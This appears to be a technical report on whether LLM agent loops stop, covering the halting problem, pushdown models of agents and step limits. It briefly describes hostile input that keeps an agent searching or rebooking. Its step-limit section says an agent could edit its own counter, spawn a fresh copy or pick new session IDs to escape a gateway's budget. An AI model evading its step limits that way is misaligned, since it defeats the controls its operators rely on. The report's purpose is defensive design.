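# Termination of LLM agents: step limits, bounded retries and ranking functions

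## What it means for an agent to stop

An LLM agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model (LLM). The model's replies can include calls to tools, such as a web search or a file editor, which the program runs before passing the results back. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and repair software, work this way. Each reply determines whether there will be another round, so the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance. A simple question may take one or two rounds and a large job several dozen, but nothing in this design guarantees that the agent will stop. The study of termination examines which agents are certain to stop, and under what assumptions. Computer scientists have studied this question for ordinary programs since the 1930s, and most of the methods that work for agents come from that research.

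### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle that drives Codex:

1. The program builds a prompt out of its instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model and gets a reply.
3. If the reply asks for a tool call (say, to list the files in a folder), the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and goes back to 2.
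4. If the reply asks for no tool, the program shows it to the user and the loop ends.

The ordinary program here is the controller, or harness. One model call together with the tool calls it triggers makes a step, and the steps an agent takes on one task make a run. (Vendors say "turn", confusingly. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and GitHub's *agent loop* use it for a step, while Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the final reply.)

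In an example run from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and then reports in plain text that they pass. The controller stops after this fourth step because it contains no tool call.

The controller is ordinary code, so a reader can follow every branch of it beforehand, while the model's reply is a random sample that depends on the whole prompt, including any text the last tool brought in from outside. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this split in its formal model, where an agent is a finite control program plus a "stochastic policy" that picks among the actions the program permits. In the cycle above, the controller checks the exit condition, but that condition depends on text the model writes. So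 a proof that the loop ends has to cover every reply the model could give or make some assumption about the model.

A single model call is guaranteed to end. The network does a finite amount of arithmetic for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the surrounding software cuts the reply off after a set number of tokens, even if the model has not signalled that it is done (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*). An agent loop built from such calls has no such guarantee. Each step finishes if the tools have time limits too, but another step may always follow.

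### Two runs of a booking agent

Koohestani and colleagues present a case study of an agent that receives the request "book a flight to London for under $500". Its overall task, Plan_Trip, calls three subtasks: Check_Calendar, Search_Flights and Book_Flight.

In one run that ends, Check_Calendar finds that the user is free from 12 to 15 May. Search_Flights returns a flight on the 12th for $430. Book_Flight buys it and returns a confirmation number. The model then writes "I have booked your flight" and calls no tool, so Plan_Trip returns and the controller stops after four steps.

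Now suppose the cheapest flight costs $540. The model issues another search request, for a departure on the 13th, which returns a fare of $565. It tries a different airport, then searches the 12th again in case the price has dropped. Each request is sensible given the last result, and the controller handles each one correctly. If no fare falls below $500 and the model never stops requesting searches, Search_Flights repeats forever and Plan_Trip never returns.

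The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, does not end such a run in Codex or Claude Code. Both controllers compact the conversation as the window fills up, replacing all of it or its older part with something shorter, and the search continues. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. A limit the user set at the start, such as "try five searches at most", could be among them.

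Published code contains loops of the same shape. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirms 68 such faults in real agent projects and reproduces one from a project named Bisheng. The loop calls a model and continues as long as the status field of the reply is empty or signals a tool call. When a reply contains a web search request, the code appends the request and a tool message to the history and calls the model again. The function has no cap on tool calls or iterations, and no timeout. Its "break" statement only exits the inner loop over the tool calls in one reply. Hou and colleagues call this an infinite agentic loop, meaning that no effective bound covers the repeated path, although any given run may well stop.

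### Three claims about stopping

Saying that an agent stops can mean that every run ends, whatever the model and the tools return. This claim involves no probabilities and must hold even for the worst possible model. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for a loop with a round counter, covering any sequence of model outputs, including adversarial ones.

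A weaker claim is that the run ends with probability one, which is called almost-sure termination. Infinite runs may exist, but their total probability is zero. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) gives the standard example, a program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The coin could land tails forever, but the probability of n tails in a row is (1/2)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

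The strongest claim, and the one that whoever pays for the run would want, is that the run ends within k steps for a stated number k.

Four versions of the booking agent show how these come apart. Assume in each case that every single step finishes.

| Booking agent | Every run ends | Ends with probability one | Ends within 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, and nothing known about the model | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
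| No limit, but at each step the model gives its final answer with probability 1/10, whatever came before | No | Yes | No, though 95.8% of runs do |
| The user names a maximum number of steps, however large, and the controller counts down from it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The controller stops after 30 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 95.8% is one minus the chance of getting through 30 steps without a final answer, which is 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%. That agent is probably good enough for many purposes, but its guarantee depends entirely on the figure of 1/10, which nobody can determine from the controller's code.

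The countdown agent example depends on the user being able to name any number. When the controller caps the length of requests, replies and tool outputs, each step has only finitely many possible outcomes. If every run also ends, then a single number bounds the length of all runs, though that number may be unknown or very large. If there were no such bound, at least one of the first step's finitely many outcomes would have to leave arbitrarily long runs possible. The same would hold at every later step, so following those outcomes would give a run that never ends, which contradicts the assumption. *A Gradual Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2026) defines a program as terminating "certainly" when a finite bound exists for the length of all its executions.

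Completion means that the run ends with the task done, which none of the claims above implies. A controller that returns at once without calling the model terminates on every run and books nothing. The agent with the 30-step limit may search 30 times and stop without a ticket. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents labels its result message "success" after a normal finish and uses a different label when the run hits its limit. But a normal finish is weak evidence of completion. Bolin notes that the message that ends the loop may be a follow-up question to the user, and a model can also report a booking that it never made. An agent can also do the task without stopping. It may buy a suitable ticket at the third step and then search for a better fare forever, so the user has a flight but the run has neither terminated nor completed.

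### What the halting problem rules out

The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936–37 that no such procedure exists. The usual proof is by contradiction. If the procedure existed, one could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

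Turing's result also applies to agents that can read and write unlimited memory, such as a collection of files that can grow without limit. Such an agent can imitate any Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's proof, so a procedure that could decide, for any such agent, whether it stops would solve the halting problem. Koohestani and colleagues classify agents by their memory and put these in the most powerful class.

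Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that predicting an agent's terminal state from an arbitrary input is "mathematically equivalent to the Halting Problem". To argue for a closely related theorem, they take any Turing machine M and any input w, and construct an agent with instructions to simulate M on w and to delete the root directory if and only if M halts. Anyone who could tell, for every agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action could then tell whether M halts.

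This is right as a statement about arbitrary agents, given unlimited memory and a faithful simulation. Instructions in a prompt can't guarantee a faithful simulation, because a sampled reply can contain a mistake at any point, so the argument is safer if a tool or the controller does the simulating. But Shi and colleagues also conclude that undecidability makes it impossible to quantify risk in advance, which does not follow. If the agent they construct has no delete tool, it never deletes anything, whichever machine it simulates. If its controller allows at most 30 steps and limits the time for each, the agent stops whether or not M does. They also mention a "NULL agent" that is always safe. The theorem rules out a single method that judges every agent correctly. It does not settle whether someone can judge a particular agent, and it does not prevent anyone from building one that stops.

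People routinely tell whether a program will halt before running it. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, a newsletter essay, describes a common misreading of the halting problem as "it's impossible to tell if a program will halt before running it". This mistake is older than agents. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,328 C programs, about two thirds of them terminating, from a 2025 competition for verification tools. Such tools get round undecidability by answering "unknown" when they can neither prove nor disprove termination. The language models in the comparison also did well. GPT-5, a model from 2025, reached an F1 score of 0.98 on the terminating programs and 0.97 on the others, where 1 is the maximum and both misses and false alarms lower the score. Its verdicts are still a poor basis for a guarantee, because it gave a valid proof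 for only 41% of its correct verdicts that a program could run for ever, and the task required no proof for a verdict of "terminates".

Someone who builds an agent has an easier task than these tools, because they can choose a controller whose termination is simple to prove. Melo and colleagues argue for this approach, stressing that undecidability concerns arbitrary systems. They propose, among other devices, a global execution counter that forces the whole agent into a final state.

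They also address the opposite objection, that the halting problem never applied to real computers because their memory is finite. This is correct in principle. A machine with a million bits of memory, about 125 kilobytes, has 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible states, and one could theoretically examine them all. But that number has some 300,000 digits, and Melo and colleagues would want designers to aim for something nearer 2⁸⁰. A simpler problem is that finite memory only makes it possible in principle to determine whether an agent stops, and the answer may be that it doesn't. A booking agent can repeat the same three searches for ever using very little memory.

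### Why it matters for security

A run that does not end costs money at every step, and later steps can cost more than early ones. The Codex controller sends the whole history with each request, so, as Bolin acknowledges, the total data sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If each flight search adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 100 searches send about 10 million tokens and 200 searches about 40 million. Compaction reduces this total, and caching, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation, can make the cost of running the model grow linearly, but that cost still rises for as long as the run continues.

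Hou and colleagues add denial of service and repeated side effects on outside systems to the list of harms. A looping run denies service by tying up capacity that other users need. Their attacker cannot change the agent's code and only supplies ordinary input, such as a document, a web address or a support ticket, that leads the model or a tool to ask for another round. For the booking agent, a travel site that answers every query with "prices are updating, please search again" might be enough. If only Search_Flights repeats, the damage is mostly wasted computation. If the loop includes Book_Flight, the user may pay for a new ticket each time, and a limit of 30 steps would still allow many tickets.

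## Why a call stack does not make an agent stop

Many agents organise their work as tasks and subtasks tracked on a stack, but this does not guarantee that they stop. When Plan_Trip calls Search_Flights, the controller puts an entry for the new task, called a frame, on top of the stack, and removes it when Search_Flights returns. Such an agent can seem bound to stop because each task passes work down to smaller ones until nothing should be left. In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Koohestani and colleagues wrote that such architectures "inherently limit the number of execution steps" and so prevent non-termination. They correct this in the current version, where they state in their discussion of the booking agent that pushdown structure (a finite control program plus a stack) does not imply termination.

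### Three kinds of memory

Koohestani and colleagues classify agents by what the controller can store between steps. An agent with bounded memory has a fixed number of possible states. One example is a voice-commanded robot that never stops, because it goes back to waiting after it carries out each order. An agent with a stack can also track nested work. If its goal is to launch a product, it may begin the subtask "develop", suspend it to write code and run tests, and then resume it. A research agent that keeps revising a file of notes has unlimited memory that it can read and write in any order, which puts it in the Turing class.

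| Memory | Equivalent machine | Must every run end? | Can one procedure decide, for all such agents, whether every run ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Finite automaton | No | Yes |
| A stack only | Pushdown automaton | No | Yes |
| Unlimited reading and writing | Turing machine | No | No |

The stack-based agent, called a context-free agent, has finite sets of control states, perceptions and stack symbols (frames), along with a starting state, a set of accepting states and a transition function δ. Perceptions are inputs such as tool results, reduced to a finite vocabulary. For a control state s, a perception a and a top frame z, δ(s, a, z) is the set of permitted moves. Each move gives a new control state and a string of frames that replaces z. If the string is empty, the task at the top returns. If the string has two frames, the move can keep the old task and put a new one above it.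 The controller cannot read a lower frame until it has removed everything above it.

Koohestani and colleagues prove that these agents recognise exactly the same languages as pushdown automata. This equivalence implies nothing about termination, because they define an agent's language as the set of finite sequences of perceptions that bring it to an accepting state. An infinite run adds nothing to that set, so giving any agent an extra branch in which it loops forever without accepting would not change its language.

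Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, reaches the pushdown class by another route, which starts from the model's limited context. The agent works on a graph of "quests", each with a fixed goal and a response that the agent fills in, and it sees only the current quest and a limited number of neighbours. Without further restrictions, a chain of quests can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. Viriyasuthee then adds restrictions that many real agents obey:

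- A new quest must be a child of the current one.
- The agent cannot rewrite the responses of past quests.
- It returns to the parent only when the current quest is complete.
- Each quest can have only a fixed number of children.

The restricted agent is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, which has at most one possible move in any situation. If the agent can set up several sub-quests and then choose among them, it is equivalent to a nondeterministic pushdown automaton.

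The two classifications differ on ReAct, a common pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Viriyasuthee puts it in the pushdown class because its context is finite and it works through one subtask at a time. Koohestani and colleagues, in their first version, put it in the Turing class because of its scratchpad. Both choices are defensible, since the class depends on whether the scratchpad counts as unlimited, but a ReAct agent can loop forever in either class.

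### The booking agent in five rules

To study termination, one can leave out the agent's perceptions and keep only the moves they might trigger. The result is a pushdown system, which *Reachability Analysis of Pushdown Automata* (Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler, 1997) defines by finite sets of control states, stack symbols and rules. Each rule applies to one control state and one top frame, and gives the new control state and the frames that replace the top one. The rest of the stack stays the same.

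Five rules are enough for the booking agent if we leave out Check_Calendar. The control state records how far the booking has got, and the top of the stack is on the left.

| Rule | Control state; top frame | New control state; replacement | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seeking; Trip | seeking; Search Trip | Plan_Trip calls Search_Flights |
| 2 | seeking; Search | found; nothing | Search_Flights returns a flight |
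| 3 | found; Trip | found; Book Trip | Plan_Trip calls Book_Flight |
| 4 | found; Book | booked; nothing | Book_Flight buys the ticket and returns |
| 5 | booked; Trip | booked; nothing | Plan_Trip returns |

The agent has only one possible run from "seeking" with the single frame Trip, which applies the rules in order and ends after five steps with an empty stack. This agent always stops, but it assumes that the first search finds a suitable fare and that the fare is still available when Book_Flight tries to buy it. A more realistic agent needs more rules, and any one of the following three makes an infinite run possible.

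| Rule | Control state; top frame | New control state; replacement | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | seeking; Search | seeking; Search | The fare is too high, so Search_Flights tries again |
| 7 | seeking; Trip | seeking; Trip Trip | Plan_Trip hands the request to a new Plan_Trip |
| 8 | found; Book | seeking; nothing | The fare has gone, so Book_Flight returns without a ticket |

With rule 6, the agent can apply rule 1 once and then rule 6 forever, while the stack stays at two frames. This is the run from the previous section in which every fare is above $500.

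Rule 7 allows one Plan_Trip to pass the request to another without end, adding a frame to the stack each time. Ordinary programs can do the same. *Model Checking Procedural Programs*, by Alur, Bouajjani and Esparza, gives an example with two true/false variables. If the procedure starts with both set to true, it calls itself with the same values, so no call ever returns. *LACUNA* (2026) describes an agent system in which the model writes code to solve a task, and that code can contain further agent calls. The paper acknowledges that such nesting has "no static bound on the depth".

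With rule 8, Plan_Trip can call Search_Flights and get a flight, call Book_Flight and get no ticket, and then start over. The agent repeats rules 1, 2, 3 and 8, and the height of the stack alternates between one and two. Search_Flights and Book_Flight return promptly every time, so a designer who checked only that they finish would miss this loop.

A stack restricts what the controller can store and the order in which it can retrieve it, but the controller can still push and pop any number of times. Tasks would eventually run out if every subtask were smaller than its parent by some measure, but a model can issue a subtask that is just as large.

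A limit on stack depth helps only with rule 7. LACUNA's runtime tracks the depth of nested calls, and a call that hits a configurable cap fails with an exception. Users can also leave the cap off and rely on the model to stop. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives every agent call a number n, the permitted depth of subagent calls below it. Neither limit would affect the runs that rules 6 and 8 allow, because those runs never need more than two frames.

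Viriyasuthee's limit on the number of children per quest stops an agent that must create a new child quest for each search from retrying for ever within one quest or alternating for ever between two subtasks of the same parent. The agent can still delegate for ever, because each child can create children of its own. Only the limits on children and depth together force the run to end. With at most three children per quest and four levels below the root, for example, the agent can create no more than 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 quests.

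### Finding the infinite runs

One large benefit of the restriction to a stack is that a program can determine whether a pushdown system has an infinite run. A configuration is the control state together with the whole stack. For a system with finitely many configurations, the check is easy, because one can draw them all and look for a cycle. But a pushdown system can have infinitely many, and the run that uses rule 7 never visits the same one twice. Checking that the agent can reach an empty stack is not enough either. Under all eight rules, the agent can empty the stack by applying the first five, but it may also run for ever. Alur and colleagues note that termination does not in general reduce to a question about which configurations the agent can reach.

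The way round this is to look at heads. A head is a control state together with the top frame, and it alone determines which rules apply. With three control states and three stack symbols, the booking agent has at most nine heads. A head is repeating if the agent can start from it, take at least one step and arrive at the same head again without ever going below its starting height. The stack may have grown in the meantime. Bouajjani and colleagues prove that a pushdown system has an infinite run exactly when it can reach a repeating head. (Their proposition concerns runs that visit certain chosen control states infinitely often. Choosing all of them gives this version.)

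One direction of the proof is simple. If the agent can leave a head and return to it without touching anything below it on the stack, it can repeat this indefinitely.

For the other direction, take any infinite run and mark each moment after which the stack never drops below its current height. There are infinitely many marks, because after any point the rest of the run has a lowest height, and every moment at that height is marked. Since there are only nine heads, two marked moments must have the same head. Between those two moments, the agent never touches the frames that were below the top frame at the first, so the head is repeating.

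Finding the repeating heads requires knowing which tasks can return and in what control state. For instance, Rule 3 puts Book on top of Trip, and Trip comes to the top again only if Book_Flight returns. The saturation method of Bouajjani and colleagues determines this by computing all the configurations from which the agent can reach a given set, such as those with an empty stack.

Working backwards one step at a time may never finish. Rule 5 alone shows why. In the control state "booked", a stack of one Trip frame empties in one step, a stack of two in two steps, and so on, so each round of the search adds a new configuration. Bouajjani and colleagues avoid this by describing the whole infinite set with a finite automaton, a diagram of states and labelled arrows that reads a stack from the top down and accepts it if it belongs to the set. The control states of the agent serve as starting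 points in the diagram. The method then adds arrows according to a single instruction:

*If the agent has a rule that takes control state p and top frame X to control state q and replacement w, and the automaton can already get from q to r by reading w, add an arrow from p to r with the label X.*

The replacement in rule 5 is empty, and reading nothing leaves the automaton in the same state, so the method adds an arrow labelled Trip from "booked" back to itself. That arrow covers stacks with any number of Trip frames. The method adds arrows but never states, so it must stop, at the latest when it has added every possible arrow. The booking agent's automaton can have at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrows.

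Carayol and Hague (2014) explain in *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* why the result is correct. The finished automaton accepts every configuration it should, because whenever it accepts the configuration after a move, the instruction has also made it accept the one before. It accepts no others, because each new arrow between two control states corresponds to a real sequence of moves. An arrow from p to r labelled X means that a task X that begins in control state p can return and leave the agent in control state r.

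For the booking agent with all eight rules, the calculation starts from the empty stack and adds six arrows.

| New arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| seeking to found, label Search | Rule 2 |
| found to booked, label Book | Rule 4 |
| booked to booked, label Trip | Rule 5 |
| found to seeking, label Book | Rule 8 |
| found to booked, label Trip | Rule 3, then reading Book (to booked) and Trip (to booked) |
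| seeking to booked, label Trip | Rule 1, then reading Search (to found) and Trip (to booked) |

Rules 6 and 7 add nothing new. The last arrow means that Plan_Trip, started from scratch, can return with a ticket, but it does not guarantee that Plan_Trip will do so.

In *Efficient Algorithms for Model Checking Pushdown Systems* (2000), Esparza, Hansel and colleagues use this information to draw a graph of heads. A rule that leaves one frame links the old head to the new one. A rule that leaves two frames links the old head to the head with the upper frame, and also to the lower frame in each control state in which the upper task can return. The repeating heads are those on a cycle.

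For the first five rules, the links are these:

- Rule 1 links (seeking, Trip) to (seeking, Search) and, because Search_Flights can return a flight, to (found, Trip).
- Rule 3 links (found, Trip) to (found, Book) and, because Book_Flight can return with a ticket, to (booked, Trip).

The other three rules only remove frames and give no links. There is no cycle, so every run of the five-rule agent ends. Adding rule 6 creates a link from (seeking, Search) to itself, and adding rule 7 creates one from (seeking, Trip) to itself. Rule 8 lets Book_Flight also return without a ticket, which links (found, Trip) back to (seeking, Trip) and completes a cycle of two heads. These three cycles correspond to the three infinite runs, and the agent can reach all of them from its starting configuration.

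The calculation is fast. Carayol and Hague trace the underlying result to Büchi, whose procedure took exponential time, and credit Caucal with the first polynomial one. Bouajjani and colleagues show that the question about infinite runs can also be answered in polynomial time. Esparza and colleagues reduce the time for finding the repeating heads to at most proportional to the number of rules times the square of the number of control states. For an agent with 100 control states and 1,000 rules, that product is 10 million, which a modern computer can handle easily. A direct implementation of the 1997 procedure grows with the fifth power of the number of control states and rules combined, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ here.

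A proof that every run ends may still be of little practical use, because the runs can be extremely long. Suppose an agent has 31 kinds of task, numbered 0 to 30. Task 0 returns at once, and every other task replaces itself with two copies of the task numbered one lower. No task leads back to itself, so the agent always stops. But a run that starts with task 30 takes 2³¹ − 1 steps, or over two billion. At one cent a step, it would cost more than $21 million.

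### Does the model fit real agents?

This analysis applies to a real agent only as far as the pushdown system describes that agent. The method needs a finite number of stack symbols, but a frame in a real agent holds text: the goal, the conversation so far and the results of tools. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a system of this kind. When the model issues a call, it suspends the current context and starts a fresh one for the subtask. When it issues a return, it discards the current context and passes only the answer back to the parent.

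If each context has a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible frames, so the theory applies in principle, but there are far too many frames for it to be practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a frame of exactly 1,000 tokens can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Yang and colleagues prove that such a system can solve any problem that takes time exponential in the length of the active context, although the stack may have to become exponentially deep. This is consistent with saturation taking time polynomial in the number of rules, because that number is exponential in the length of a context. Under their definition, the system has no result if the first context never returns, and they limited the number of iterations in their experiments.

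If frames can hold text of any length, the guarantee no longer holds, because a single frame could serve as the tape of a Turing machine. *Reachability analysis of first-order definable pushdown systems* (2015) shows that saturation with infinitely many stack symbols never gives a wrong result but may fail to finish. It does finish for some kinds of data, for example if frames contain arbitrary names that the rules can only compare for equality. Booking references could meet this condition, but the free text that a language model reads and rewrites does not.

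In practice, one would replace each frame with a short label, as the eight rules do with "Search". The label discards information, which can cause false alarms. Suppose the controller records the number of attempts in the frame for Search_Flights and refuses a sixth. The real agent then stops retrying, but a model that labels all of these frames "Search" still contains rule 6 and its infinite run. If the rules cover every move the real agent can make, a verdict that every run ends is reliable, but an infinite run found in the model may not be possible in the real agent.

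Leaving out a real move is much more dangerous, and shared files make this easy. The pushdown model assumes that the controller's decisions depend only on the control state and the top frame. A coding agent that writes notes to a file during one subtask and reads them during another violates this assumption, because the notes remain after the first subtask's frame is popped. If only a fixed amount of that information matters, such as whether the tests passed, the control state can include it. If the file can grow without limit and the agent can reread any part of it, the agent belongs in the Turing class.

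Viriyasuthee finds that agents that can retrieve their own earlier quests regain the full power of a Turing machine only if the retrieval is stateful, so that the agent can keep track of an unlimited number of distinct references. Retrieval that depends only on a query of limited length, as in common document-search systems, leaves the agent in the pushdown class. Koohestani and colleagues point out that their classification covers the controller's memory but not the power of the tools, so one has to establish separately that each tool call finishes.

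Finally, Koohestani and colleagues assume that the model takes every permitted move with probability above zero. Real models may not, for instance if the controller always uses the model's most likely reply. This doesn't affect a proof that every run ends, since removing moves cannot create an infinite run. But if the method finds an infinite run, that run may never happen in practice. For example, Rule 6 permits an endless search, but a given model might always stop after three attempts. Even if the model can always try again, endless retrying may have probability zero. Whether it does is a question for probabilistic versions of the pushdown model.

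### More than one agent

Koohestani and colleagues also consider systems of several agents. Their argument is sound for agents with bounded memory, because one can treat the group as a single agent whose state lists the states of all its members. Three agents with 10 states each make one agent with 1,000 states, which is still finite. Their claim that several stack-based agents together stay in the pushdown class is false in general, because one cannot usually merge two stacks into one.

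Two agents, each with its own stack, can simulate any Turing machine if they share a control program with finitely many states that can push and pop on both stacks. The left stack holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, with the nearest cell on top, and the right stack holds the rest, with the cell under the head on top. To write a symbol and move right, the program pops the old symbol from the right stack and pushes the new one onto the left stack. To move left, it replaces the top of the right stack with the new symbol, then moves the top symbol of the left stack onto the right one. If a stack runs out, the program treats the missing cell as blank.

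Suppose the tape contains 1 0 1 1 and the head is on the third cell. The left stack holds 0 1 and the right stack holds 1 1, both listed from the top down. If the program writes a 0 and moves right, the left stack becomes 0 0 1 and the right stack becomes 1. The tape now contains 1 0 0 1, with the head on the fourth cell. The program can access only the top of each stack, but it can reach any cell without losing the rest by moving symbols from one stack to the other.

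*A Note on the Complexity of Model-Checking Bounded Multi-Pushdown Systems* (2012) cites a stronger classical result, that two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine even if there is only one stack symbol. Each stack is then a counter, so two agents could do this by tracking only how deeply nested their tasks are. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no procedure can decide, for every such pair of agents, whether all their runs end.

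Nobody would deliberately build a booking service like this, but a planner and a reviewer have the same structure if each has unfinished subtasks and they take turns according to a shared status field. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the order in which agents act and their shared memory may require a more detailed model.

Their claim does hold for some common designs. If an agent calls a subagent and waits for it to return, the subagent's frames can go on top of the caller's, so there is only one stack. The same is true if only one agent in the group has a stack and the others have bounded memory, since their states can become part of the control state. Agents that exchange nothing don't need a joint model, because each can be checked separately. *Reachability Analysis of Communicating Pushdown Systems* (2012) mentions another case, where agents share memory but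 a strict order of priority decides which one runs. A task that interrupts another must then finish before the other resumes, so one stack is again enough.

Agents that switch back and forth freely while each is in the middle of its own subtasks fit none of these cases. *Reachability Problem for Weak Multi-Pushdown Automata* (2013) concludes that models with several stacks are usable for verification only under further restrictions. *Scope-Bounded Reachability in Valence Systems* (2021) reports that the first restriction researchers tried was a limit on the number of switches.

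## Step limits

A fixed limit on the number of steps makes any agent stop, even one with unlimited memory, for which no general procedure can decide termination. The controller alone enforces the limit, so the agent stops whatever the model replies and whatever the tools return. This guarantee depends on several assumptions about the controller, and common frameworks don't meet all of them by default.

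### The counter argument

The controller sets a counter to 0 when the run begins. Before each step, it checks whether the counter has reached a fixed number n. If it has, the controller ends the run. Otherwise, the controller adds one to the counter and takes the step. Nothing else changes the counter.

Each step raises the counter by one, so after k steps the counter is at k. Another step can begin only if k is less than n. So the run has at most n steps, and if each step finishes, the run ends.

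With n = 30, the booking agent that never finds a fare under $500 searches for at most 30 steps. This holds even if a hostile travel site keeps prompting it to search again, since the proof doesn't depend on why the model continues. The limit also bounds the running time. If no step takes longer than six minutes, 30 steps take at most three hours.

The controller should increment the step counter before each step rather than after it. Otherwise, a step that fails with an error might skip the increment. If the controller catches such errors and continues, an agent whose every step fails could run forever with the counter at 0.

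Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, states the argument in a lambda calculus, a small formal language whose programs consist entirely of functions. A loop in such a language is a function that receives a copy of itself and may call it. In Liu's version, fixₙ e is a loop with body e and bound n, and it runs on an input v according to two rules:

- If n is 0, the loop returns v unchanged.
- If n is greater than 0, the body e runs on v, and the copy of the loop that it receives is fixₙ₋₁ e.

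For an agent, the body is one round of work. It calls the model, runs the tool the model chose, and then either returns or calls the copy. Suppose the booking agent starts with a bound of 2. It finds a fare of $540 and calls the copy, which has a bound of 1. That copy finds a fare of $565 and calls the next copy, which has a bound of 0. The last copy just returns the record it received of two failed searches.

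By Liu's termination theorem, fixₙ e ends after at most n unfoldings (uses of the second rule) if every model call and tool call ends. The proof is by induction on n. When n = 0, there is nothing to unfold. When n > 0, the loop unfolds once and the body can then call the copy, which takes at most n − 1 unfoldings by the induction hypothesis, so the total is at most 1 + (n − 1) = n.

A limit of n steps also limits cost, but the bound Liu states is too low for a typical agent. Liu multiplies n by the price of the most expensive single call, assuming that each step makes at most one call. With 20 steps and one cent per call, the maximum would be $0.20. But a step normally includes a model call and a tool call, and when Liu tests the bound on real runs, the formula allows two calls per step, which raises the maximum to $0.40. A safe bound multiplies n by the highest price of a whole step, including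 every tool call that one reply can trigger.

Liu also checked the main theorems, including termination, in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Coq development contains 42 theorems, with no gaps in the proofs. It treats model and tool calls as functions that always return a result, an assumption that Liu acknowledges may not hold for real services. The proof therefore guarantees termination only if each call ends.

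### What the proof takes for granted

A cap on output tokens ends the model's computation, but a broken connection can leave the controller waiting for a reply that never arrives. The request therefore needs a timeout as well.

Tools need timeouts because a step limit can't stop a tool call that never finishes. For example, a shell command that waits for someone to press a key can keep the agent on the same step for ever. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, developers using the Python version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can give a tool a time limit and have the controller raise an error when the tool exceeds it. The source code of a Rust agent kit on Docs.rs sets a default limit of 100 model calls and a default timeout of five minutes per tool call. With one tool call per step, those defaults still allow more than eight hours of waiting for tools.

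The agent must also be unable to change the counter. A coding agent with shell access could edit a counter stored in an ordinary file, or start a second copy of itself with a fresh one. A similar problem arises in LangGraph, a framework that represents an agent as a graph whose nodes do the work, if a developer keeps a home-made counter in the graph's shared state. According to LangGraph's documentation, any node can write to any part of that state, and by default the new value replaces the old one. A termination proof then has to cover the code of every node. LangGraph's built-in limit avoids this problem because the scheduler does the counting.

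Another option is to count calls outside the agent's program. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a gateway between agents and models that counts the calls in each session and refuses any above a set maximum. However, the callers supply the session's identifier, so an agent that can choose a new identifier gets a new allowance. The counters also expire after an hour by default, so the maximum limits the rate of calls but not their total. With a maximum of 25, an agent that waits out the hour each time could make nearly 600 calls a day indefinitely.

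Finally, the counter has to survive a crash. Suppose the controller keeps it in memory, the program crashes at step 29 and a supervising program restarts the task from the beginning. If this happens every time, the agent never reaches its limit of 30 and never stops. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, a pre-release product, saves the results of model calls to prevent this. After a restart, it replays the loop's code with those results, which restores any counter in that code to its old value.

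A deliberate reset does the same damage. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove by induction on the attempt counter that a single loop ends, and point out that the proof fails if a later step can restore attempts the loop has already used. Anthropic explains that its Claude Agent SDK starts a new turn count if a user's message is still waiting when the agent reaches the turn limit. The limit therefore applies only to the work on one message, so a program that keeps sending messages can keep the agent running. But the SDK's spending total carries over between messages until someone clears the conversation.

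### What a limit counts

Most frameworks count model calls, under various names. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one model call plus any resulting tool calls, which is the same as a step in this report. Other limits count something else, and each leaves some quantity unbounded.

| The limit counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Turns | How many tools one reply can call |
| Graph steps | How much work happens in parallel within each |
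| Messages | How long each message is, and what it costs |
| Tokens | How long tools take and what they do |
| Seconds | How many steps and purchases fit into the time |
| Money | How many steps the agent takes if they cost nothing |

The gap in the first row could cause problems for the booking agent, because a single reply can request ten tickets. TanStack's *maxIterations*, which documents a similar limit in a JavaScript library, warns that one iteration can produce many parallel tool calls and recommends a separate check for anyone who needs to limit the number of calls.

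LangGraph's recursion limit counts super-steps, which can confuse its users. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, the developer nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls but stayed within a limit of 50. A reply explains that each model call takes one super-step, as does each round of tool calls, however many calls run in parallel. The 60 tool calls came in about 16 rounds, so the run used about 33 to 35 super-steps. A limit of 50 messages would have stopped the run, because the model calls and tool results made 77 messages.

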